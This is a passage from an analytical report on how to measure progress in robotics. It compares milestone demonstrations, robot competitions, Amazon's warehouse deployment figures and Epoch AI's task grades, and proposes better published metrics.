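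The robots also practised the specific tasks in the events. The company collected less than nine hours of demonstrations for most tasks, and about eight for the sock. This is much less than earlier methods needed, and a version that started from a standard vision-language model, without π0.6's robot training, didn't complete any task. Epoch AI notes that the robot turned the key to the right angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had learned those particular locks. Nobody has shown it opening a different lock, and it was about five times slower than a person.

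Harvey (2025) warns in *The Robot Olympics Are Here* that a slightly wetter sponge or different lighting could change the outcome, and would like to see many trials in many kitchens. Physical Intelligence did not choose the tasks, which makes its attempt more informative than most company demonstrations. It also published its average success rate, 52%, alongside the medals. When people say that robots beat Holson's challenges within months, they usually mean the medals. The average is a better starting point for measuring progress, because another company could attempt the same tasks and report its own.

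Holson's events also show why people are bad at guessing which milestones are far away. Physical Intelligence cites Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. So a forecaster who ranks household tasks by how hard they feel will often get the order wrong. The company thinks the silver-medal task of making a peanut butter sandwich is harder than the gold-medal task of using a key.

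### Hotel rooms and microwaves in Beijing

Organisers can make milestones more comparable by having many robots attempt the same task on the same day. The second World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing in August 2026, included 21 contests based on work in places such as hotels, factories and homes. Zhang (2026) reports in *Humanoid robot games put real-world skills to the test* that the games as a whole had 666 teams, 2,056 robots and 51 events, up from 26 events the year before.

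In the hotel contest, more than ten teams had 30 minutes to move luggage, restock a guest room and make beds. Judges looked at how many tasks each robot completed, how smoothly it moved and whether it hit anything. In the restaurant contest, robots had to put a snack in a microwave and set the timer to five minutes. They lost points if they were off by more than a minute, and could also lose points for spilling a drink. A separate contest for robot hands included weighing powder and picking up beans with tweezers.

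These work contests also allowed remote-controlled robots, which got half the credit of autonomous ones. This gives teams a reason to automate but makes the final scores hard to interpret. If tasks count equally and the judges halve the total for remote-controlled robots, one that does all three hotel jobs gets 1.5 points and beats an autonomous robot that does only one. A higher winning score next year could come from better policies, better remote operators or a switch from remote control to autonomy. The organisers could avoid this confusion by publishing separate results for autonomous robots.

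Results in the games' athletic events are easier to compare across years because 100 metres is always the same distance. The Conversation reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran it in 8.64 seconds, almost a second faster than Usain Bolt's world record. Winning times could show a meaningful trend, but only for running on a flat, predictable track. The hotel contest is more relevant to the work people want from robots, and its results could also be compared across years if the organisers kept the room, the luggage and the scoring unchanged.

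A city official, Liu Weiliang, called each completed task a trial run for the real world and saw performance at the games as evidence of commercial viability. That seems too optimistic for a 30-minute contest, because a hotel needs to know how well a robot handles hundreds of different rooms and how often someone has to step in.

At the games, Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, proposed a more demanding milestone. He said the robot industry's "ChatGPT moment" would come when a robot can enter an unfamiliar environment and complete about 80% of everyday tasks from simple instructions. He thought this could happen within two or three years, and within ten at the latest. His October forecast that robots would tidy a room on instruction by 2027 is compatible with this one because it concerns a much narrower skill.

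Unlike the coffee test, Wang's milestone requires transfer and sets a number. But 80% could mean that a robot is reliable at four out of five kinds of task, or that it succeeds four times out of five on average. A robot that cooks, cleans and folds perfectly but can't iron would do well on the first reading. One that fails at every task 20% of the time would meet only the second, and few people would trust it to carry hot coffee. Someone would also have to decide which everyday tasks to include. Figure's 56% doesn't measure progress towards Wang's 80%, because it covers only three chores that the company chose and trained for.

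### One date, many attempts

Milestones do have advantages over benchmarks. A test such as LIBERO can saturate without anyone outside robotics noticing, and researchers may keep reporting scores long after the scores have stopped being very informative. If a robot walks into a stranger's home and makes coffee, people will notice and understand what happened without needing a formula. Milestones also test a complete system, including its hands, battery and speed. Physical Intelligence's trouble with the shirt sleeve would not have shown up in a test of software alone.

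But a milestone gives a forecaster only one date, and that date depends on how many people try. Suppose robots can make coffee in a random home 5% of the time. If companies make 60 independent attempts, there is a 95% chance that at least one succeeds:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A robot that fails to make coffee in 19 homes out of 20 would probably fail the coffee test if only one company tried, and only once. With enough attempts, one would probably succeed, and headlines would report that a robot had passed. The date of the first success therefore depends partly on how much companies care about the milestone.

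A first success also doesn't show how soon a useful product will follow. In 2010, a robot folded 50 unfamiliar towels without a failure. But it needed 25 minutes per towel, which made it no use to a laundry, so commercial towel folding at DYNA's scale took roughly another 15 years. A forecaster who tracked minutes per towel instead of waiting for the first success would have had a better idea of how much progress was still needed.

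Companies can also train for the demonstration. *Tau Robotics humanoid robot cooks its founder a burger* (Edwards, 2026) reported on 5 December that a humanoid had made a burger from start to finish in one continuous take and then tidied up. The video ran at four times normal speed. A continuous take can't be edited together from the best parts of several attempts, but a company can still repeat the whole task until one attempt works. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has a 90% chance of producing at least one good take in 22 tries. The video is evidence that the robot can cook a burger, which is impressive, but not that it can do so reliably.

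The coffee test could become a useful measure if people repeated it. An independent group could recruit 100 householders each year and send every robot to each home once, without telling developers beforehand which homes. It would publish the success rate, the time taken and the number of times someone had to step in. With 100 homes, the success rate would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points, enough to distinguish a robot that sometimes works from one that usually does. Using new homes each year would prevent developers from training for particular kitchens, and fixed rules would keep the results comparable.

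Figure could produce something similar sooner by repeating its Bay Area test in September 2027 with the same three chores and scoring, but in 30 new homes. With 420 trials each year, it would have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of about ten points, though the improvement would need to be somewhat larger if results within a home are correlated. Running Helix 2.5 again in the new homes would show whether they were easier.

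## Robots at work: what deployment figures show

A coffee test in 100 homes would give forecasters 100 trials a year. Amazon's package-sorting arms make that many attempts in seconds, and the company pays for every failure. But a company that uses robots chooses their tasks, arranges the building around them and decides which results to publish. Its figures can therefore improve a lot without the robots getting any better.

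### A million robots, several thousand arms

Amazon had 1,000 robots in 2013 and passed one million in mid-2025, according to Robotics and Automation News (2025). The number doubled about every 14 months on average, but growth has slowed. BTW Media puts the fleet at more than 520,000 by 2022, so the last doubling took about three years.

Most of these robots never pick up an item. A typical one slides under a storage unit called a pod, lifts it and carries it to a worker, who takes out the ordered items. In an October interview cited in 虎嗅网's *百万台机器人之后，亚马逊还在解决取货难题* (2026), Scott Dresser, a vice president at Amazon's robotics business, said the company has only several thousand arms that handle goods or packages. That is less than 1% of the fleet. Amazon expects to more than double the number of arms in 2026, so a chart of arms would look very different from a chart of all robots.

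The totals are also too vague to plot a trend. In May 2025 Amazon said it had deployed more than 750,000 robots. It installed its millionth the next month, and in October 2026 the figure was still "more than a million". The fleet could have grown by 1% or by 30% in those 16 months.

Amazon also says that robots play a role in 75% of customer orders. As BTW Media points out, this isn't the share of the work that robots do, because an order counts even if a robot only carries a pod and people do all the picking and packing. The Independent's comparison of the million robots with Amazon's roughly 1.5 million employees is misleading for the same reason.

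### Vulcan's speed and the share of items it handles

Amazon uses the name Vulcan for two systems that handle the goods themselves. One stows new stock in fabric pods, and the other picks items customers have ordered. The pods' bins hold a jumble of products behind elastic bands.

*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes the stowing robot. A person checks each item, sets aside unsuitable ones such as liquids, and puts the rest on a conveyor that feeds three robots. Each robot has up to 32 items waiting and chooses one that should fit a gap it can make in a bin. One machine pulls the bin's elastic bands aside. The arm then pushes over the items already in the bin with a metal plank and feeds in the new one using conveyor belts built into its gripper.

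In March 2025 the robots stowed 224 items an hour, and people on the same floor stowed 243. Human reviewers also graded 100,000 of the robots' attempts and found that 85.9% succeeded. In another 9.3% the robots kept hold of the item and could try again, and the remaining 4.8% ended in a defect, usually an item on the floor. If these rates also applied in March, each robot caused about 13 defects an hour.

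The speed comparison leaves out some human work. With one person feeding them, three robots stow 672 items an hour, 2.8 times as many as a person stowing by hand, but other people have to pick up dropped items and repair the machines. The measured speed also depends on which hours are counted. In a separate test, one robot with the same planning method stowed 308 items an hour, 37% more than the March average. Amazon could truthfully have advertised either figure, but the test may have left out stoppages or used emptier pods.

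*Vulcan Pick* (Park, Kulick and colleagues) describes a picking station that filled real customer orders for six months. Software first examined photographs of the bins and sent a request to a person instead of the robot if the item was hidden, wedged in or hard to grip by suction. The table covers the requests that reached the robot from January to March 2025.

| Stage | Requests | Share of those assigned |
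|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the robot | 6,561 | 100% |
| Robot tried to take the item | 5,157 | 78.6% |
| Robot extracted the right item | 4,690 | 71.5% |

The robot succeeded in 90.9% of its attempts but completed only 71.5% of the requests that reached it. Engineers improving the grip need the first figure, and a warehouse manager needs the second. A forecaster would most like to know what share of all customer requests the robot completes. The system is meant to take up to 80% of those requests, so at this rate it would complete at most about 57% of the total.

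In more than 60% of requests before Park and colleagues introduced the photo filter, the robot found no safe way to take the item. If its attempts succeeded as often then as they did with the filter, it completed at most about 36% of requests. The filter roughly doubled that figure by sending the robot easier work.

The picking station ran for about six hours each weekday, including time spent waiting or fixing early faults, so it received roughly 17 requests an hour and completed 12. When Amazon introduced Vulcan in May 2025, it said the robot could pick and stow about 75% of item types at speeds comparable to those of its employees. The March results support this claim for stowing, but the picking station's output was far below a person's.

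Amazon has expanded Vulcan slowly. BTW Media reports that the pilot in Spokane, Washington, had six stowing robots and that Amazon planned to add 30 more. In May 2025, Hogg (2025) wrote that further rollouts in the United States and Germany would follow in 2026, but Dresser now expects wider use in 2027. The count of several thousand arms includes simpler robots that sort packages, so it can't be used to work out how many Vulcans are in use. When 虎嗅网 wrote about Vulcan in October 2026, it still gave success rates from early 2025, and measuring progress since then would require at least one later figure.

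### From a contest to a warehouse

In 2016 Amazon held a contest in which robots had to move products between a shelf and a plastic box. *Team Delft's Robot Winner of the Amazon Picking Challenge 2016* (2016) estimates the winner's speed at about 100 items an hour, compared with 400 for a person. Vulcan's stowing robots later reached 224 items an hour, compared with 243 for people. On these figures, robots appear to have gone from 25% to 92% of human speed in nine years.

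Much of that rise comes from changes in the job. The human reference fell from 400 to 243, partly because stowing in a crowded pod is slower work. In 2016 one robot did the whole task, whereas Vulcan has a person who feeds it items, a machine that turns them the right way round and another that opens the bands. Vulcan's task is harder in other ways, since it must handle millions of products instead of a few dozen. The robots have clearly improved, but these two ratios don't show by how much.

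Deployment data are much better for comparing two methods at the same time. *Demonstrating Large-Scale Package Manipulation via Learned Metrics of Pick Success* (2023) tested methods for choosing which package Robin, a robot arm, should pick off a conveyor next. According to 虎嗅网, the best learned method succeeded in 93.73% of picks and the best conventional one in 92.28%. Each method made about 1.16 million picks, which gives a margin of error of roughly 0.05 percentage points. With the 10 to 20 trials typical of robot papers, nobody could have detected the difference. *Learning to Optimize Package Picking for Large-Scale, Real-World Robot Induction* (2025) describes a later test with a million picks per method.

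Robin's success rate also depends on the sample. The 2023 research gives 94.4% for one set of picks near the centre of packages, and BTW Media cites 98% for normal operation over a longer period. A forecaster who took 93.73% from one report and 98% from the next would infer progress that might not have happened.

### Humanoids and industry totals

Deployment figures for humanoids in factories are less detailed. The Chinese battery maker CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs, and Epoch AI reports that the company claims 99% reliability at human speed. This is impressive because the connectors hang on flexible cables, which twist and sag. But the figure means little without the number of attempts it is based on. Even if it is accurate, a robot that plugged ten connectors into each pack would fail on at least one connector in about 10% of packs.

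Figure released an uncut, hour-long video of a humanoid sorting packages. The company claims 95% accuracy, but the robot was about four times slower than an average worker. The video gives forecasters a clear task and a known length of time, which most demonstrations don't. It was still a demonstration rather than a deployment, because nobody was relying on the robot to get the packages out.

Other humanoids at work include Agility Robotics' Digit, which carries boxes in warehouses, and UBTECH's Walker S2, which moves loads on production lines, according to Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World*. The article also quotes opposing forecasts from 2025. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, thought general-purpose humanoids were a few years away, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought the first profitable deployment of humanoids "with minimal dexterity"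 was more than ten years away. Companies could buy thousands of humanoids without settling this disagreement, because Brooks's forecast is about profit.

Counts of robots shipped are a poor guide to what robots can do. Unitree sells humanoids that can pick things up, but buyers mostly use them for research or demonstrations. Most of the millions of robots on factory floors repeat fixed movements. An arm that welds the same joint thousands of times a day adds as much to the count as one that can handle unfamiliar objects, so the total rises when carmakers build factories, whether or not robots have become more capable.

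Market values are also an unreliable measure of deployment. Epoch AI puts the warehouse robot market at $10–15 billion, growing by 15–20% a year. But two of the estimates it cites for 2025 are $6.5 billion and $9 billion, a difference of about two years' growth at that rate. Market values can also rise because prices do, even if companies install no more robots. The research firm Interact Analysis found that orders for warehouse automation grew 7% in 2025, but warned that higher steel and labour costs had inflated the value of projects.

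### What commercial measures mean

Companies and analysts report several other measures, each of which can rise for reasons other than better robots.

| Measure | Definition | What it shows about capability | What else changes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units shipped | Robots delivered to buyers in a period | Buyers expect the robots to be useful | Prices, subsidies, purchases for research or display |
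| Operating hours | Total time the robots spend running | The machines can keep going | Fleet size, easy tasks, remote control |
| Items per hour | Items handled correctly, divided by hours | Speed on the items the robot gets | Item mix, helpers, whether idle time counts |
| Interventions per hour | Times a person helps or takes over, per robot-hour | How often the robot can't continue alone | Filters, rules for stepping in, how fast the robot works |
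| Uptime | Share of scheduled hours when the robot can work | Reliability of the machine and software | Technicians, spare parts, shorter schedules |
| Cost per completed task | All costs divided by tasks done correctly | Whether the robot can compete with other ways of working | Wages, rent, robot prices, building design |
| Repeat orders | Further purchases by existing customers | The robot was useful enough to buy again | Discounts, long contracts, few alternatives |

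Cost per completed task comes closest to what a business cares about, but it depends heavily on wages. Suppose that a warehouse pays its workers w dollars an hour, and use Vulcan's stowing speeds. In an hour, a robot does work that would take a person 224/243 of an hour, but needs a third of the feeder's time. To break even, the robot can cost at most

w · (224/243 − 1/3) ≈ 0.59w

per hour, including repairs and damage. With wages of $25 an hour, this is about $14.70. With wages of $15, it is only $8.80. The same robot could therefore be profitable in one country and lose money in another, and a rise in wages could lead to more sales without any change in the robot.

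Redesigning the workplace also lowers costs. At its warehouse in Shreveport, Louisiana, Amazon aims to cut the cost of serving customers in peak periods by 25%. The building combines robots with new storage, new workstations and 30% more maintenance and engineering staff than an earlier one, so a lower cost wouldn't isolate the robots' contribution. Amazon's accounts don't list robots separately either. *Amazon to boost spending on AI and other technology by $20 billion* (D'Innocenzio, 2026) reports that the company expects $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, including robots, computer chips and satellites.

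Uptime is a percentage of scheduled hours, so a robot with higher uptime may still be available for less time. A robot with 95% uptime on a 30-hour weekly schedule is available for 28.5 hours, while one with 80% uptime on a 140-hour schedule is available for 112. Amazon wanted its stowing robots to run for more than 20 hours a day, seven days a week, but its early picking station was closer to the 30-hour schedule.

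The number of interventions per hour is misleading without knowing how long each one lasts. If a robot needs help four times an hour for 30 seconds each time, one person could in principle look after 30 robots. If each intervention takes ten minutes, the same person could look after only 1.5. Ando adds in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI* that a robot with few collisions may still depend on an engineer who keeps restarting it, or on staff who arrange access before every run.

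Remote control can hide even more labour. Loki Robotics says that its cleaning robots have worked eight-hour shifts in offices and on campuses for more than six months, but also that many unusual situations required teleoperation. A robot that works alone for eight hours would have the same operating hours as one that a person controls for three of those hours. Teleoperation can still make commercial sense, such as when operators in a cheaper location each supervise several robots. But forecasters of autonomy need the company to publish how much of the time a person was in control.

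Repeat orders are harder to stage for publicity, since the customer has already seen how the robots work. But a large order book can come from very few customers. The warehouse automation company Symbotic reported about $22.5 billion of outstanding orders in 2025, largely tied to Walmart and a joint venture called GreenBox. These orders are strong evidence that the system suits Walmart's warehouses, but weaker evidence that it would suit other retailers.

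### Epoch AI's 14 tasks

In February 2026 Epoch AI published a survey that avoids some of these problems by assessing what robots can do rather than counting the robots companies own. Epoch defined 14 tasks and collected evidence on reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places or objects. It gave each task one of five grades, based on the best robot of any shape.

| Grade | Meaning | Tasks |
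|---|---|---|
| Early research | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assemble IKEA furniture; cook simple meals |
| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Connect cables inside a PC; insert small objects; water plants; clean a kitchen; take out the trash |
| Validated in lab | Most of the skills work fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sort packages; fold basic laundry; tidy a bedroom |
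| Pilot deployment | Robots do real work in a limited area or role | Transport a person in a building; deliver food |
| Production deployment | Commercial use has proven its economic value | Pick and place varied items; navigate underwater |

All three navigation tasks have one of the top two grades, while only one of the 11 other tasks does. Epoch AI explains that a robot can be 10 cm off course without harm when crossing a room, but not when reaching for a glass. It also finds that robots do best where people can design the surroundings for them, as in a warehouse.

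Repeating the survey would be cheap because it needs no robots, and the task definitions are specific enough to reuse. In the furniture task, for example, the robot must assemble a furniture model it hasn't trained on, taking at most four times as long as an average person. Epoch AI could also grade past years using old papers and videos, which would give several data points at once.

The grades would make a poor trend line. They have an order but no fixed distance between them, so an average would mean little. A grade can also stay the same when robots improve a lot. Figure's September test showed much better transfer to unfamiliar homes, but folding laundry and tidying a bedroom would probably keep the same grade because Figure rented the homes itself.

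Robots can also be capable of a task before anyone deploys them to do it. Epoch AI thinks robots can already sort packages well enough for real use, but gave the task a lower grade because it knew of no deployment. A single contract could raise that grade without any technical progress.

A year's changes in Epoch AI's 14 tasks would also be hard to interpret. Two are already at the top, so only 12 can move up. If three of those did, the estimate for robot tasks in general would be 25%, with a 95% interval of about 5% to 57%, even if Epoch AI had picked its tasks at random.

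The grades also depend on what companies reveal. The picking task is defined as requiring more than 99% reliability, and Epoch AI gave the task its top grade partly because roboticists said in interviews that warehouse robots achieve 99% or 99.9%. But Amazon's papers report success rates of 85.9% for stowing and 90.9% for attempted picks. The roboticists may have been thinking of newer versions, other robots, or only failures that cause damage, which happened in 0.24% of stowing attempts. If Amazon publishes a figure above 99% next year, the published rate will have risen by about ten points, but the grade won't change.

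Epoch AI could build a better series from the evidence behind the grades. For each task, it could list the best documented success rate, speed relative to a person, performance in unfamiliar places, and the number of trials. Many entries would be blank at first. But a forecaster would learn more from seeing a success rate rise from 50% to 80% under the same definition than from seeing a task stay in the same category.

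### Do paying customers show what robots can do?

The best argument for deployment figures is that customers are hard to fool for long. A company can film a robot until one attempt works, but a warehouse manager sees every dropped item and pays people to clear up. Commercial towel folding was convincing for this reason, even though the task was narrow. Users can also abandon a robot after deploying it. *Introducing Blue Jay and Project Eluna* (Greenawalt, 2025) presented Blue Jay, a system of several coordinated arms, as one of Amazon's newest warehouse technologies in October 2025, but Amazon had stopped using it by late February 2026.

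Amazon is an unusual customer because it also develops the robots. It can pay for years of poor results in the hope of saving money later, and it doesn't have to publish prices or compare its robots with a competitor's. An independent company that bought robots, used them for a year of normal work and then placed a larger order would provide stronger evidence.

Deployment also lags behind capability. Vulcan began picking real orders in October 2024, and wider use is due in 2027. In the meantime, engineers have to connect the robot to warehouse software, train staff, make spare parts and arrange for people to take over failed requests. When Vulcan rejects a request, another robot has to carry the pod to a person, which can cause congestion elsewhere. Benchmarks don't measure this work. The delay also differs between products, so a forecaster can't correct for it just by moving the deployment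 curve back three years.

The language models that topped robot benchmarks in November 2026 had been out for less than a month by early December, so they can hardly have affected deployment figures yet. If they prove useful at work, the effect may appear suddenly, because companies can install new software on robots they already own, but it will take longer if the robots need new hands or sensors.

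Companies also start with the easiest profitable jobs. Vulcan works on the top and bottom rows of pods, where people would need a ladder or have to crouch, while people handle the middle rows. Once companies have automated the easy jobs, they may give robots harder ones, so success rates could fall while the robots improve, as with RoboArena's free choice of tasks. Deployment figures are therefore more useful as a minimum estimate of what robots can do. If a robot reliably earns money at a task, robots can do that task under those conditions, but an absence of sales doesn't show that they can't.

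### What companies would have to publish

A usable series of deployment figures would follow the same task at the same sites every quarter. The company would publish the total number of requests for that task, how many its filter let through, how many the robot attempted, and how many it completed correctly. Publishing these four numbers would have prevented most of the confusion about Vulcan. Breaking the results down by product type would show whether a higher success rate came from easier goods.

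The company would also have to count the minutes of human work per 1,000 completed tasks, including feeding, remote control, repairs, cleaning up and handling failed requests. Ando proposes a standard card on which developers would report measures such as interventions, teleoperation time, setup time and energy per task, or write "not measured". A company could add damage, scheduled and actual hours, and total cost. Companies are least likely to publish cost, because competitors and suppliers could use it, but an outside auditor could publish a cost index that starts at 100 and shows only the change.

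Even complete records would be hard to compare over time, because the filter that selects the robot's requests changes as the robot improves. To measure the robot's ability on ordinary work, Amazon could send it 1,000 random, unfiltered requests a year and count every refusal as a failure. The margin of error would be about three percentage points. At the early picking station's pace, each year's test would take ten working days.

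Amazon could also assign a small random share of each year's requests to the previous year's software, using a handful of its thousands of arms. The old software would then handle the same products, with the same pods and staff, as the new software. Amazon already compares methods this way, as the Robin tests show.
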